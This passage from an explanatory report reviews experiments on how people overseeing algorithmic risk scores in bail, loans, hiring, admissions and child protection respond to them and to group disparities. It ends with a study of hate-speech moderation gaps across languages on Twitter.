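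That comparison uses two different baselines. The researchers measured the score's influence relative to each person's own first answer for people who predicted twice, and relative to the average answer of people who saw no score for everyone else. But a simpler measure also improved. With the plain score, the average departure from the score was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and asking for a prediction first cut this gap to 0.6 points. Radiologists and people matching faces still deferred to wrong advice after committing to an answer. Answering first may therefore make people treat groups more alike without making them much better at catching errors.

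Predicting risk is only part of a judge's job, because a judge must also weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 people either to estimate risk or to make decisions, in bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans. They kept the two tasks separate because asking people to estimate risk might make them give it more weight when deciding.

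In the bail cases, detention fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants when participants saw the score. Participants also wrongly detained a smaller share of low-risk defendants. But the racial gap grew. Green and Chen report that it went from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, though the detention rates above imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

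The gap widened for two reasons. The score lowered participants' estimates of risk more for white defendants than for Black ones, and it made participants respond more strongly to the risk they estimated. Participants who saw the score were less likely than those who didn't to detain someone whose risk they put at 30%, and more likely to detain someone whose risk they put at 60%. A court that introduced such a tool could therefore detain fewer people of both races and make fewer false positives, yet treat the races less equally than before.

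Results were worse for the loan applications. The score cut participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet they rejected about as many applicants with it (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). They had become more cautious, which offset their lower risk estimates. When they estimated the risk at 30%, the score raised the chance of rejection from 8.7% to 18.8%. With the score, participants rejected slightly more people who would have repaid, in a programme meant to help people on low incomes.

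None of these participants was a judge or a loan officer. Green and Chen cite other research in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. This suggests that professionals can also respond unequally to the same kind of tool, although it doesn't show whether the scores or the judges' use of them caused the difference.

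### Stereotypes and discriminatory advice

Reviewers might accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

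In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Participants would therefore have been more likely to accept a mistaken prediction of poor performance for a minority teacher, because of their beliefs about the teacher rather than trust in machines. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they did not find this effect of the stereotype. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

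The European Commission's research centre tested a related worry, that overseers will let a discriminatory system discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done an adding task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

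About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Without AI, they slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports that conclusion, at least where overseers receive only a general warning.

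The overseers did not defer much to the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. But a weak influence can still matter if it always favours the same group. If the AI always favoured the man in a mixed pair and overseers agreed 55% of the time, men would get 55 of every 100 places and women 45.

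Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred men chose more men, but to the same extent with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. In their conclusion, Gaudeul and colleagues write that overseers overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched them. That pattern would appear even if the AI had no effect on how much overseers' preferences influenced their choices. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the AI made people's prejudices more influential, and it doesn't support the idea of selective adherence.

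The study provides no catch rates either, because the researchers did not count how often overseers rejected wrong recommendations. It would also have been hard to agree on which recommendations were wrong. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%), so an overseer who rejected the generic AI's recommendation of a man might have corrected discrimination but chosen the applicant who performed worse. In interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An employer who wants overseers to catch discrimination will probably have to tell them that it counts as an error.

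### Reviewers who resist the score

Experienced staff do not always pass on a system's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this during real admissions at a selective US university. Officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on how likely the applicant was to be admitted. The researchers had trained two models on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but scored more than 70% of applicants differently. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

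Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when admissions officers saw the higher of the two models' scores, even when the models disagreed substantially. So if a model had underrated some group of applicants, its scores would probably have done them little harm at this stage. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other information that the model lacked, and the university did not use the score to accept or reject anyone automatically.

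This is reassuring about the model's influence, but not about the fairness of the result. Officers who disregard a score gain nothing from it when it is right, and any bias of their own remains. There is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place, so Lee and colleagues could not measure false positives or false negatives for any group. Every officer saw a score of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without one. The university intended the scores partly to help officers decide which applications to read first, and a low score might matter more at that stage than in the final decision.

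Child-protection workers in Allegheny County seem to have reduced a racial difference in investigation rates. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and co-authors that compared the workers' decisions with decisions based on the risk tool alone. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations of Black children's cases at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. When workers made the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

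Whether the workers' changes made the errors more equal depends on which cases they changed. Suppose the tool alone would investigate 70% of calls about Black children and 50% of calls about white children, and workers investigate 60% and 51%. The gap falls from 20 points to 9. The workers spared Black families needless investigations if the calls they dropped were false positives. But if some were true positives, they left Black children in danger, and the narrower gap would not show it. The workers' response to the faulty scores suggests that they have some ability to recognise risk, but we can't be sure because of the selective labels problem.

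Professionals can also use their discretion to favour a group for reasons unrelated to error. Lee and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac on risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend, as the score predicts, and still think that someone so young deserves a shorter sentence.

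### People whom a missed case leaves unprotected

Comparisons between groups usually classify each error by the group of the person the system assessed. This works for breast screening, where both a false positive and a false negative harm the woman who was scanned. In other settings, the two errors harm different people.

| Decision | Who a false positive harms | Who a false negative harms |
|---|---|---|
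| Breast screening | The woman recalled needlessly | The woman with an undetected cancer |
| Bail | The defendant | Victims of a new crime |
| Child protection | The family, including the child | The child |
| Benefit fraud checks | The claimant | Taxpayers |
| Police face searches | The person wrongly arrested | Victims of an offender who stays free |
| Content moderation | The author of the post | The people it attacks |

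Suppose a court wrongly releases ten defendants from group A and ten from group B, and each of them injures one person. An audit that counts errors by the defendant's group finds no difference between the groups. But if eight of the people injured by group A defendants and four of those injured by group B defendants belong to group A, that group suffers 12 of the 20 injuries. To see this, the court would have to record who was harmed as well as who was released.

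Leniency towards defendants from one group does not always benefit that group as a whole. If reviewers release more defendants from group A, fewer members of that group are wrongly detained, but other members may be victims of those who reoffend. Which effect is larger depends on how well reviewers choose whom to release. When they release people who pose little risk, there may be almost no extra victims.

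Hate speech on social media shows how much harm missed cases can do. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Twitter changed owners. Three native speakers labelled each tweet in a sample of 540,000 across eight languages. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy, which implies roughly 225,000 hateful tweets in those languages that day.

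Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Moderation may not explain why the other 20% were gone, since tweets that weren't hateful disappeared almost as often and some authors delete their own posts. Twitter was no more likely to remove hateful tweets that were violent or had drawn a lot of attention than other hateful tweets. These results cover the whole moderation process, so they don't show whether the software failed to find the tweets or moderators saw them and left them up.

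Removal rates did not clearly differ by language, although the researchers could have detected only a large difference. To find out what moderators could achieve, they simulated a system in which software scores every tweet and moderators read the highest-scoring ones first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Hateful tweets are so rare that moderators would have to read about 22 tweets in that group for each hateful one they found.

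The simulated system, with the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported, prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. People attacked in those three languages would have had little protection, even if individual moderators were equally careful in every language.

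Authors, by contrast, benefit where there are few moderators, because their harmless posts are less likely to be removed by mistake. An audit of wrongful removals could therefore make it look as if Twitter treated Arabic speakers well, even though Twitter had left people attacked in Arabic posts with almost no protection.

Replacing the missing moderators with software would not solve this. Tonneau and colleagues found that every model they tested either flagged a lot of harmless content or missed a lot of hate speech, often because it confused crude language with attacks on a protected group. The models did particularly badly in non-European languages, so if the platform removed everything they flagged, speakers of those languages could have more posts wrongly removed and also see more hate speech.

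More moderators would help, and the researchers estimate that the platform could afford them. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of its annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages about 7.9%. In the simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators greatly reduced exposure in German, while a similar result in Arabic took at least ten times as many. With a fixed budget, a manager trying to prevent as much exposure as possible per moderator would staff German first and might never get to Arabic.
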